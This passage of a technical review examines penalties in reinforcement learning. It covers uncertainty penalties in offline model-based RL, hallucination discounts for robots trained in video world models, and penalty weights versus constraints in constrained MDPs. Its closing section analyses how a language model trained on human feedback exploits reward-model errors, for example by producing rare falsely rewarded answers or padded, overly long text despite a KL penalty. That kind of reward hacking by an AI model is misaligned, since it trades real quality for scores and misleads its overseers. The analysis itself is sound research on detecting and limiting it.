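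2. The car can arrive at such a place only as the drive ends, so it never practises leaving.
3. Training uses the estimated value of that place to update the places before it, but never updates the estimate itself. Some of these estimates are much too high by chance.
4. The policy favours actions with high estimated values, so it heads for the places with the largest overestimates.
5. Each update carries the error backwards. An error of ε at the end of a five-step run adds γ⁴ε to the estimate four steps earlier, which is 96% of ε at γ = 0.99. The errors compound as training continues.

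The estimated values on one benchmark dataset grew beyond 10¹⁰. Exploitation of the learned rewards could explain this only if the model predicted rewards of about 10⁸ per step, but its actual average was 3.96, the same as in the true environment. In a small test environment where the agent moves around a plane, Sims and colleagues inserted the correct values only at edge-of-reach states. These made up just 0.4% of the states in training, but correcting their values solved the problem completely.

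The penalties had helped because model uncertainty tends to be higher far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. But the match is loose, with correlations of only 0.27 to 0.49 between MOPO's penalty and a direct measure of uncertainty about the values. RAVL targets that uncertainty instead, by training several value functions and using the lowest of their estimates in each update. Unlike the penalties, this form of pessimism doesn't disappear when the dynamics model improves.

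A high benchmark score therefore doesn't show that a penalty has controlled model exploitation, but the result doesn't show that model errors are harmless either. Sims and colleagues note that dynamics models for these benchmarks are very accurate, and that the two problems may occur together in other settings. They kept a penalty on model uncertainty in tests with camera images because it improved the results. Singh's first rebuilt simulators also failed to predict falls, which is an error in the dynamics and not only in the values.

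### Which estimate, and how large a weight?

The penalties in use are only approximations, so their design matters. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared six uncertainty estimates on HalfCheetah and Hopper. To test the estimates on the behaviour that a penalty has to prevent, they trained policies without any penalty and selected the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They then replayed the imagined states and actions in the true environment to measure the model's error at each step.

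Four of the estimates, including those used in MOPO and MOReL, performed similarly. On HalfCheetah, their rank correlations with the true error were 0.78 to 0.82 on data from other recorded policies, but only 0.58 to 0.61 on exploitative policies. There was no such drop on Hopper, where the correlations on exploitative policies were 0.73 to 0.79. The other two estimates did much worse and had almost no correlation with the error on exploitative HalfCheetah policies. The best estimate overall was usually the standard deviation or variance of the whole ensemble, which combines the spread each network predicts with the disagreement between networks.

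Errors often came in spikes, after which the imagined run could return to realistic states. When Lu and colleagues treated the worst 1% of errors as events to detect, the four better estimates gave a random spike a higher penalty than a random ordinary step 92% to 93% of the time. But because ordinary steps outnumber spikes 99 to one, average precision, which measures how many of the flagged steps are real spikes, was only 0.20 to 0.27. A penalty heavy enough to suppress the spikes therefore also penalizes many accurate predictions.

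The estimates detected model error better than they detected distance from the recorded data. This is useful if model error is the problem, because the agent can still use accurate predictions in unfamiliar places. It may also explain why the penalties are only a rough remedy for edge-of-reach states, which depend on distance from the starting data and can occur even where the model is perfect.

Careful tuning made a large difference. The original MOPO experiments used penalty weights and run lengths of 1 or 5. An automated search by Lu and colleagues chose weights from 0.21 to 39 and runs of 5 to 47 steps, depending on the dataset, and raised the average score over twelve datasets from 34.2 to 65.2. A simpler version averaged 49.0 with the same settings for every dataset: runs of 20 steps and a penalty weight that adjusted automatically towards a fixed target. Much of the weakness of the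 earlier results therefore came from the settings, not from penalties as such. But the best weights differed by a factor of almost 200, so an engineer can infer little about the right weight for one dataset from the best weight for another.

Averages over a whole dataset can also hide local failures. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Score-based Models for Generating Penalization in Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that existing penalties misjudge uncertainty near "cliff regions", where the density of the data changes sharply. A robot's joint limit can create such a region, because the joint visits angles up to the limit and none beyond it. These regions may contain important information, such as the end point of a navigation task.

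Their bound on model error shrinks with the square root of the number of records, like the penalty of Jin and colleagues, so it is ten times larger in a region with one record than in a neighboring region with 100. An uncertainty estimate that changes only gradually across the boundary will be too high on the side with more data, too low on the other, or both. Liu, Fang and colleagues instead train a diffusion model to estimate how steeply the log density of the data changes at each point, and use this estimate as the penalty. They report better results than strong recent methods on two benchmark suites, D4RL and NeoRL.

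### Robots trained on generated video

More favourable evidence comes from robots that learn from generated video. The policy is a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The world model generates the frames that should follow those movements, and a separate model assesses whether the robot has completed its task. Objects in the video may drift, vanish or move without being touched. If such a *hallucination* looks like success, training rewards the movements that led to it.

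Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, reduce the reward for suspicious video. They train a detector by comparing generated clips of eight frames with what the camera actually recorded, using measures of visual content, depth, motion and image quality. During policy training, the detector gives each clip a hallucination score H between 0 and 1, without needing the real frames. The reward R then becomes

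(1 − αH)R

where α sets the strength of the discount. At α = 0.3, a success in completely hallucinated video still earns 70% of its reward, so this is a soft remedy. Unlike a subtracted penalty, it cannot make a positive reward negative if α is at most 1, which removes one reason for the agent to end episodes early. The training method then compares each reward with the average of a group of attempts and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt in a group has the same H, the discount cancels out.

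In a small test where people labelled 18 of 50 clips as hallucinated, the detector gave a hallucinated clip a higher score than a normal one 94% of the time. A score based on image quality alone did so only 31% of the time, which is worse than chance, so sharp frames do not indicate accurate physics.

Policy training used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of object-handling tasks. The table shows success rates in per cent after 200 training steps.

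| Task group | Before training in the world model | Trained without the discount | Trained with α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Object | 36.3 | 49.6 | 52.2 |
| Goal | 48.2 | 64.0 | 61.6 |
| Average | 48.7 | 60.9 | 63.7 |

Training in the world model without the discount produced most of the 15-point improvement. The discount added about 3 points, mainly on the Spatial tasks. On Object, the lead switched between the two versions during training, and the undiscounted policy reached the highest success rate, 54.2%, after 120 steps. On Goal, the discount lowered success at α = 0.3 but raised it to 66.2% at α = 1, which Chen and colleagues attribute to worse hallucinations in the Goal tasks. The best discount strength again depended on the task, and they found it by comparing success rates on those same tasks.

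Chen and colleagues also tested the policy on a physical G1 robot, which had to put a tissue in a box and headphones on a stand. It succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, compared with 29 for an earlier world-model method and 27 for the policy before this training. A difference of three attempts could easily be due to chance, and they call the evidence preliminary.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, discard doubtful successes instead of discounting them. Their world model generates video from random noise, so the same movements can produce different videos. When an imagined attempt seems to succeed, they replay its movements with new noise and drop the attempt from training if the replay seems to fail. On four groups of LIBERO tasks, this raised average success from 49.4% to 52.3% with a world model that had seen no data from those tasks, and from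 54.5% to 57.1% with one that had seen ten demonstrations per group. Long tasks gained the most, 5 to 6 percentage points, because errors have more time to accumulate.

Discarding and discounting thus brought similar average gains, although the experiments differ too much to rank them. The replay test also misses any false success that appears in both videos. It added only 1.2 points on tasks with new objects when the world model had not seen them and its predictions were poor. On a physical robot arm, the complete method raised success from 50.0% to 71.7% over 120 attempts per policy, but the baseline was the policy before any training in the world model, so the replay test's contribution is unknown.

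### Training without a penalty

In Ni and colleagues' slot-machine example, the agent tries an unfamiliar option and adapts to the result. They extended this approach to simulated robots with a method called NEUBAY, which has 100 dynamics models and uses the same one throughout each imagined run. It also gives the policy a memory of the episode so far. The policy can then learn to recognise which kind of environment it is in.

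The main obstacle was the fault that Sims and colleagues had found. Without a penalty, value estimates became far too high, and Ni and colleagues corrected this with much longer runs. After H imagined steps, the target for the starting value is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴQ

where Q is the estimated value at the end of the run. The rewards come from the dynamics model, whereas the last term comes from the value estimate that may be badly wrong. At γ = 0.99, its weight is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.37 after 100 and 0.007 after 500. Long runs therefore make the result depend less on uncorrected values and more on the accuracy of the model.

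On most tasks, a quarter of NEUBAY's runs lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. Each run stops when disagreement between the models exceeds the highest level found in the recorded data, so the method still relies on an uncertainty estimate, but uses it to limit the training environment rather than as a penalty. Stricter limits made the runs shorter and the results worse. When the limit was lowered to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the recorded data, the average score on twelve D4RL walking and running datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the estimated values rose far above actual performance. This supports the argument that short runs cause severe overestimation when nothing else keeps the estimated values low.

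Ni and colleagues also added an ordinary uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY and varied its weight. They scaled u to average 1 on each dataset, which makes the weights more comparable. The table gives average scores.

| Benchmark | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL walking and running (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
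| Handling objects with a robotic hand (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Finding a way through a maze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Small penalties made little difference on the first benchmark, and every penalty reduced the average on the others. The comparison somewhat favours the version without a penalty (λ = 0), because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for it.

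The best cautious methods still had higher averages than NEUBAY on all four benchmarks: 83.6 against 80.1 on D4RL walking and running, 73.3 against 64.7 on NeoRL, 28.1 against 21.1 on the robotic hand and 64.9 against 28.8 in the mazes. (NEUBAY's last two averages include tasks that the table leaves out because NEUBAY scored zero on them.) NEUBAY set new records on 7 of 33 datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. As the slot-machine example would suggest, it did relatively well on data from poor policies, where it was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets, compared with only 3 of 15 for data from moderately good policies that covered a narrow range of behaviour.

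The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On the medium Hopper dataset, adding a penalty raised NEUBAY's score from 54.2 to 105.8, while in the mazes even the smallest penalty sharply reduced performance, eliminating most of it. Ni and colleagues chose their settings by testing the finished policies in the true environment, which they describe as common practice in this field. An engineer with only recorded data cannot run that test and so has no direct way to tell whether a penalty would help or hurt on a new task.

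## Can a penalty weight always be found that reproduces a constraint?

Many of the failures so far came from errors in the model or in the uncertainty estimate. But even with a perfect model and exact measurement of the penalised quantity, some constraints have no matching penalty weight if the penalty is the ordinary kind, which subtracts λ from the reward for every unit of that quantity. Penalties that apply only above the limit can reproduce a constraint at a finite weight.

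### The constrained problem and its dual

A CMDP asks for the policy π with the highest expected return J(π) among those whose expected cost C(π) is at most a limit b. The *Lagrangian* combines the two in a single score:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − b)

For a fixed λ, the term λb is the same for every policy, so maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, where c is the cost of a step. Let D(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy achieves. D(λ) is never below J*, the best return within the limit, because L is at least as high as the return for any policy that keeps to the limit. The *dual problem* is to find the weight λ* ≥ 0 that makes this upper bound as low as possible. The difference between D(λ*) and J* is the *duality gap*.

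If the agent can use any policy, including random ones, the duality gap is zero. Return and cost are both averages under the occupancy measure d(s, a), divided by 1 − γ, so both are linear in d. Occupancy measures must also satisfy one linear equation per state, which balances the visits to that state against the transitions into it. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses these facts to rewrite the CMDP as a linear programme, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints. A linear programme with a solution has no duality gap. The solution converts back into a policy that takes action a in state s with probability d(s, a)/Σ d(s, a′), where the sum runs over all actions a′.

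So λ* gives the right value for J*, but it may not give the right policy. The best policy within the limit maximises L at λ*, but other policies may too, and training an agent on the reward r − λ*c does not favour the best policy within the limit over these others.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a blog post, gives an example with one state and two actions. The agent must take the first action at least half the time, although it gives one unit less reward than the second. If the agent takes the first action with probability x, the penalised score is −x + λ(x − ½), where λ is the penalty weight. The best x is 0 for any λ below 1 and 1 for any λ above 1. At λ = 1 every x has the same score, so the score does not single out the correct answer of ½. The post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves at random, every strategy does equally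 well, but only the even mixture is safe if the opponent can adapt.

### A task that no fixed weights can enforce

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same failure in a more natural task. A robot must spend at least a third of its time monitoring each of two regions, R₁ and R₂, and as much of the rest as possible at its base, R₀. From R₀ it must move to R₁ or R₂, and from either region it can stay or return to R₀. The best policy chooses between the two available moves with equal probability in every state, so the robot spends exactly a third of its time in each place.

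A designer who uses fixed weights pays the robot 1 for each step in R₀, λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂. There are four cases:

- *The weights differ.* The robot never visits the region that pays less.
- *The weights are equal and below 1.* The robot spends half its time in R₀, the most it can. This leaves half for two regions that together need two thirds.
- *The weights are equal and above 1.* In the long run, the robot spends no time in R₀.
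- *Both weights are exactly 1.* Every step pays the same, so every policy is optimal, including one that never leaves R₁.

The optimal multipliers are λ₁ = λ₂ = 1. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that finding the right policy among the maximisers at these weights is exactly as hard as solving the original problem.

Such ties are common. An unconstrained MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so some deterministic policy maximises the Lagrangian at λ*. If every optimal policy under the constraint is randomised, this deterministic policy achieves the same Lagrangian value but does not solve the constrained problem.

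However, little randomness is needed. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proves that, for discounted returns with M constraints, some optimal stationary policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic policy. With a thousand states and one constraint, the agent needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions. But *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that the best deterministic policy can be worse than the best randomised one by as much as the whole difference between the best and worst policies. Designers may still want a deterministic policy, because a company may struggle to justify choosing at random what each customer sees.

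### When the right answer is not even a tie

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025; revised October 2026) gives an example in which no penalty weight reproduces the constrained solution. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. Since cos x falls as x grows, the solution is the largest permitted x, which is arcsin ε. For ε = 0.6, this is about 0.64, where cos x is 0.8.

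A fixed penalty minimises cos x + c sin x instead. This function is concave over the range, so its minimum is always at one end. For c below 1 the minimum is at π/2, where sin x = 1 and the constraint is violated. For c above 1 it is at 0, which easily satisfies the constraint but has the worst possible objective value, 1. At the correct Lagrange multiplier, c = ε/√(1 − ε²) = 0.75, the constrained solution is the function's maximum, with a value of 1.25, while the minimum is still at π/2, with a value of 0.75.

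The trade-off curve shows the best achievable objective at each level of the constraint. In general, optimizing a weighted sum can reach only the points where this curve coincides with its convex envelope. Plan B in the earlier table of routes lies between A and C in a dent, where the curve departs from the envelope, so no λ selects it.

Randomising the choice of x removes the dent in the trade-off curve. Choosing x = π/2 with probability 0.6 and x = 0 otherwise gives an average sin x of 0.6 and an average cos x of 0.4, which is better than the 0.8 from a fixed x with the same sine. A CMDP permits this kind of mixing, so its trade-off curve has no dents, and at worst several policies tie under the penalty. The dents can return if the designer requires deterministic behaviour or if the neural network can represent only some of the possible policies.

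### The case against fixed weights

Ramirez and colleagues conclude that a fixed weighted sum is often the wrong default for a non-negotiable requirement. They recommend starting from the constrained problem and then choosing a method that suits its structure and scale. They give two arguments for this besides the existence of constrained solutions that no penalty weight can reproduce.

The practical problem is that a weight sets the trade-off between the objective and the penalized quantity, and the designer cannot tell in advance what level of that quantity will result. In one example from Ramirez and colleagues, which replicates an earlier experiment, a neural network must have at least half of its parameters set to zero. Finding an acceptable weight took seven complete training runs. In another test, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They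 tried 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average close to 50%, the six largest pushed it to 75% or more, and none came within one percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier adjusted during training, 15 reached the target. Accuracy was 84% with the multiplier and 74% with the fixed weight that came closest to the target. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight between 1 and 2.15, so this test shows that tuning a weight is laborious, not that it is impossible.

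They also argue that a stated limit improves accountability. Anyone who raises the limit from 0 to 2% has visibly relaxed the requirement. Lowering a penalty weight may have the same effect, but it looks like routine tuning, and there is no stated level to check the result against.

The position has limits, most of which are stated in the paper. It does not apply to preferences or to quantities that have no meaningful threshold. A solution that satisfies a constraint on training data may violate it on new data, but this is also true of penalised solutions. The experiments concern classifiers and sparse networks, not reinforcement learning. Ramirez and colleagues also exempt classical penalty methods, which penalise only violations of the limit instead of the whole cost.

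### Charging only for the violation

This exemption matters, because a penalty on violations can succeed where a weighted sum fails. It replaces the objective with

J(π) − κ max{0, C(π) − b}

which leaves the return untouched within the limit and charges κ per unit beyond it. Such a penalty is *exact* if its maximisers are the solutions of the constrained problem. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that for convex problems it is exact whenever κ > λ*. For a CMDP the argument takes one line. If π breaks the limit, then

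J(π) − κ(C(π) − b) < J(π) − λ*(C(π) − b) ≤ D(λ*) = J*

so every violating policy scores less than the best permitted one.

In the monitoring task, any weight above 1 on each region's shortfall reproduces the constraint. With a weight of 2, the coin-flipping policy scores 1/3, while a policy that spends half its time in R₀ and a quarter in each region scores 1/6. The same kind of penalty also solves the nonconvex cosine example, but at ε = 0.6 the weight must exceed 2, well above the multiplier of 0.75.

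How large must κ be if nobody knows λ*? The Slater constant ζ, the largest margin by which any policy can satisfy the constraint, provides a bound. Take a policy π̃ with that margin. Its score at λ* is J(π̃) + λ*ζ, which cannot exceed D(λ*) = J*. With rewards between 0 and 1, returns differ by at most 1/(1 − γ), so

λ* ≤ (J* − J(π̃))/ζ ≤ 1/(ζ(1 − γ))

At γ = 0.99, λ* is at most 10 if the margin is 10, and at most 1,000 if the margin is 0.1. In *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025) prove a version of this bound for models estimated from samples: λ* ≤ 2(1 + ω)/(ζ(1 − γ)), where ω is the size of a small random perturbation they add to the rewards. They note that the margin ζ is hard to estimate in practice, but that any positive lower bound on it will do. A designer who knows one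 policy that satisfies the constraint comfortably can therefore calculate a sufficient weight.

The exact penalty is harder to use than an ordinary one. It depends on the policy's *expected* cost, C(π), so the designer cannot simply subtract it from the reward at each step. Training has to estimate C(π) first, then penalise each unit of cost by κ if the estimate exceeds the limit b, and by nothing otherwise. Near the limit, the penalty per unit jumps back and forth between 0 and κ. *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (2024) also derives a condition under which a finite penalty factor returns the policy to the permitted region, but it assumes that training finds the global maximum of the penalised objective.

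### A smooth penalty and its small violations

Squaring the violation removes the jump. The penalty is then β max{0, C(π) − b}², and the added penalty per extra unit of cost rises gradually from zero at the limit. The best policy will therefore exceed the limit slightly if doing so brings any reward. In the monitoring task, a shortfall of v in each region adds 2v to the time in R₀ and incurs a penalty of 2βv², so the best choice is v = 1/(2β). At β = 50 the robot spends 32.3% of its time in each region instead of 33.3%. A larger β reduces the shortfall, but no finite β removes it.

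For many purposes a small, known violation is acceptable. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, prove that a fixed quadratic penalty can get arbitrarily close to the constrained optimum. Their agent must explore as evenly as possible, defined as maximising the entropy of its occupancy measure, while staying within a limit. The penalty weight β must grow in proportion to 1/ε to bring both the loss and the expected violation down to ε. The result holds for the final policy, not just for an average over training, but the number of practice runs needed grows steeply as ε shrinks.

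The proof requires a zero duality gap and a well-behaved relationship between the policy's parameters and its occupancy measure. Wolf and colleagues verify the second condition for finite problems in which each state has its own adjustable action probabilities, but not for neural networks in general. The entropy in the objective also helps because it rewards spreading out, which rules out the kind of tie that makes fixed weights fail in the monitoring task.

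In a grid world, 92% of the policies from the paper's method were within 0.01 of satisfying the limit over the last 1,000 training epochs, compared with 51% for a tuned method that adjusts a multiplier. Once β was large enough, raising it further barely changed the final result but lengthened training, from about 5,000 epochs at β = 1 to 10,000 at β = 100. On a simulated cart and pole, which the theorem does not cover, 94% of late policies met the limit, compared with 53% for the other method.

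### Adjusting the weight during training

The most common way to handle the choice of λ is to adjust it during training, so that the designer sets only the limit. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) presents one such method, RCPO, which adjusts λ more slowly than the policy. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, RCPO converges to a policy within the limit. One assumption is that every local minimum of the penalty used to guide training satisfies the constraint. The paper does not prove that the resulting policy has the highest reward available.

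RCPO was tested on six simulated robots whose average motor torque had to stay below 25% of the maximum. Each cell in the table gives the torque, then the reward.

| Robot | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 100 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 2.4%, 12 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 14.3%, 329 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
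| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 30.5%, 119 | 24.3%, 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, 0 | 13.9%, −2 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 16.7%, 957 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

None of the fixed weights tested suited all the robots. At λ = 0.1, Swimmer and Humanoid still exceeded the limit, while HalfCheetah earned no reward. RCPO stayed well below the limit on Ant and came close to it on the other five robots, slightly exceeding it on three. On Walker, training with no penalty satisfied the constraint anyway and did much better than RCPO. The test covers only a few widely spaced weights, so it shows that a weight chosen for one robot may fail on another, but not that carefully tuning the weight for each robot would fail.

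An adjusted multiplier also tends to oscillate, because λ and the policy respond to each other with a delay. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, attribute both unsafe and overcautious phases of training to this delay. Slowing the multiplier down doesn't help if the optimal policy must be random. In the example with one state and two actions, a slow λ gives the policy time to reach one extreme before λ changes, so the policy keeps swinging between never taking an action and always taking it. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that x settles at ½ if λ moves faster than the policy, and notes that nearly all two-speed learning methods for CMDPs move λ more slowly.

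Theorists have often avoided the problem by averaging over policies. The method of Buckley and colleagues, for example, outputs a *mixture policy*, which picks one of the policies from training at random and follows it. The mixture nearly satisfies the constraint even if the individual policies alternate between satisfying and violating it. But the designer has to store every policy, and any single draw may violate the limit badly. Practitioners therefore usually deploy the last policy, to which the guarantee does not apply.

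Several recent methods make the last policy itself converge. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, add a small bonus for randomness to the reward. This removes the ties, because exactly one policy then maximises the Lagrangian at each λ. In the monitoring task at λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, all policies earn the same reward before the bonus, and adding it makes the even coin flips that solve the problem the best policy. In general the bonus moves the solution slightly, and it has to shrink as the required accuracy rises. Unlike most earlier proofs, theirs does not assume that the agent can start in every state.

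Another approach, the *augmented Lagrangian*, combines the multiplier with a quadratic penalty on the violation. The penalty takes effect as soon as the constraint is violated, and the multiplier removes the small shortfall that the penalty alone would leave. In the cosine example, adjusting the multiplier alone never converges, because the constrained solution sits at the top of the arch. At ε = 0.6 and λ = 0.75, adding (κ/2)(sin x − 0.6)² makes that solution a local minimum once κ exceeds about 1.95. Ramirez and colleagues recovered the correct solution at every constraint level they tested with PI control, an equivalent method in which the weight depends on the current violation as well as the accumulated ones. The drawback is an extra setting that the designer may have to tune for each problem.

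### Keeping the multiplier after training

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept that the policy may never settle and make use of the switching. They treat the multiplier λ as part of the state. During training, the agent learns the best behaviour for each of many values of λ. After training, λ keeps adjusting to what has happened, and the agent responds to its current value.

In the monitoring task, λ₁ tracks how far the robot has fallen behind in R₁. When the deficit pushes λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂, the robot stays in R₁. As the deficit shrinks, λ₁ falls below 1 and the robot returns to R₀. Neither behaviour solves the task alone, but over 1,000 periods of ten steps each, the robot spent an average of one third of its time in R₁. An ordinary method that relearned its policy as λ changed responded much more slowly. In one run, λ₁ passed 1 after about 382,000 periods, but the policy changed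 only after about 390,000, and the deficit kept growing until then.

They prove that the long-run averages will meet every requirement with probability one, and that the expected reward will be within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where η is the multiplier's step size and B is the largest possible gap between any step's reward and its required average. They assume that some policy can meet all the requirements with room to spare, and that training has found the best behaviour for each λ. In a larger simulation with four regions, all 100 test runs met their requirements.

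The method requires the system to keep measuring the constrained quantities after deployment, and its guarantee applies only to long-run averages. A robot may neglect a region for some time before the multiplier sends it back. Such a temporary violation is harmless in routine monitoring, but not when the constraint is a limit on collisions.

### Limits on an average and limits at every step

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) warn in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* that a CMDP limits only the average cost, so its optimal solution may combine rare catastrophes with excessive caution the rest of the time. In a simulated driving task, they trained an agent whose average cost was slightly below its budget, but individual episodes often exceeded the budget, sometimes by more than a factor of two. A second version of the agent, which tracked the cost so far and had a constraint on the expected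 *excess* over the budget, had far fewer high-cost episodes and only a slightly lower return.

Limits that apply at every step are easier to reproduce with a fixed penalty than limits on an average. *Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints* (2019) proves that, under certain assumptions, a feasible problem with limits at every step is equivalent to an unconstrained one with bounded rewards. Any sufficiently large penalty works for these limits, because the right amount of violation is zero. For a limit on an average, the penalty has to be set so that the agent is indifferent between the behaviours it must mix to meet the limit.

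The size of the penalty needed depends on the task. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no violation can raise the return by more than 100, so a penalty of more than 100 deters an immediate violation if the agent has a permitted alternative. But if an action makes a violation unavoidable 500 steps later, discounting reduces the penalty to 0.7% of its size, so it may have to exceed 15,000 to deter that action. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) derives conditions for a sufficient penalty, which depend on the discount factor, the system's dynamics and the shape of the reward. It also warns that an arbitrarily large penalty may hinder exploration or make the problem numerically unstable.

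The difference between the two kinds of limit matters more when the model is wrong. In the earlier table of routes, plans A, B and C have uncertainties of 0, 1 and 5, and the model greatly overrates C. If the *expected* uncertainty may be at most 1, the mix with the highest predicted value takes A 80% of the time and C 20% of the time. Its predicted value is 14.4, but its true value is 8.4, which is worse than always taking A. The optimiser uses its whole allowance on C because C has the largest predicted gain per unit of uncertainty, 4.4 against 3 for B, but that gain comes from the model's error.

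The same limit selects B, which is worth 12, when it is applied to each plan separately. A penalty on each plan's uncertainty above 1 would also select B, but only with a weight above 4.75.

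## Does a KL penalty stop a policy from exploiting a learned reward model?

When engineers train a language model on human feedback, the reward comes from a learned model that is bound to be wrong somewhere. The usual remedy is to penalise the policy for moving away from a *reference policy*, normally the language model as it was before this stage of training. With this method, engineers don't try to estimate where the reward model is wrong, but hope that it is accurate for the kind of text the reference policy produces.

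### The objective and its solution

Here the state is a prompt x and the action is a complete answer y. Training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the learned reward, π the policy, π₀ the reference policy and β the penalty weight. The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the policy's own answers. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A policy that drops half of the reference policy's output and doubles the probability of the rest has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

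A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the logarithm for a whole answer is a sum with one term per token. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, in which each token receives its own share of the penalty and the reward model's score is added only at the end of the answer.

If the policy can take any form, the best one has a simple formula, which appears with different notation in the work of Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*:

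π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. An extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability, but language models assign every string some probability, so this excludes no answers in practice.

### One false reward

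Suppose the reference policy gives a certain worthless answer once in a million times. The reward model mistakenly scores it at 1,000 and scores everything else close to 0. If q is the answer's old probability and α its new one, the change costs

α ln(α/q) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − q))

Giving the worthless answer 1% of the time produces a KL divergence of 0.08 nats and adds 10 to the average reward. Giving it every time raises the divergence to 13.8 nats and the added reward to 1,000. The divergence grows only with the logarithm of the increase in probability, so even a millionfold increase incurs only a small penalty.

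A large enough β suppresses the worthless answer, but it also suppresses learning. The last column shows how much training would favour an answer that really is one point better.

| β | How often the policy gives the worthless answer | Change in the odds of a really better answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Practically always | × 2.7 |
| 50 | 99.8% | × 1.020 |
| 100 | 2.2% | × 1.010 |
| 145 | 0.1% | × 1.007 |

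Replacing the penalty with a hard cap on the divergence doesn't solve this. A cap of 0.1 nats still lets the policy give the worthless answer 1.2% of the time, which raises the average learned reward by 11.9. If real quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the same cap allows average quality to rise by at most 0.45 points. Optimising the learned reward under the cap therefore still favours exploiting the error over improving real quality.

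The cap does have one advantage over the penalty. If the false reward were 10,000, the capped policy would still give the worthless answer only 1.2% of the time, whereas the penalised policy at β = 145 would give it almost every time.

### Low average error and a bad policy

This reward model would pass almost any ordinary test. Its average error on the reference policy's answers is 0.001 points, because it scores all but one in a million of them correctly. Training still leads the policy to produce the answer that the model scores wrongly.

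The formula for the best policy shows how far this can go. If all other answers score 0, the penalised policy gives the false answer more than half the time once its reward exceeds

β ln(1/q)

If the average error is fixed at a small positive value ε, a false answer with probability q can have a reward of ε/q. As q shrinks, ε/q grows much faster than β ln(1/q), so for any fixed β, a rare enough error can cross the threshold, however small ε is. With ε = 0.001 and β = 1, an answer with a probability of one in 10,000 can have a false reward of 10, which is enough for the policy to give that answer 69% of the time after training.

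This conclusion would not hold if every possible answer had a probability of at least q_min under the reference policy. No single error could then exceed ε/q_min, and even unpenalised training would lose at most 2ε/q_min. But language models can write so many different answers that q_min is far too small for these bounds to be useful.

The other way is to bound the reward. With rewards between 0 and 10 and β = 1, a false answer can't cross the threshold unless its original probability is above one in 22,000. A KL penalty can therefore work well against errors that are rare and limited in size, but it is weak when the reward model overrates something the reference policy already does often. For example, if a tenth of the reference policy's answers are padded and the reward model overrates padding, always padding adds only 2.3 nats to the KL divergence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*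 lists repetitive, overly long and stylistically exaggerated answers among the typical results of exploiting a reward model.

### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

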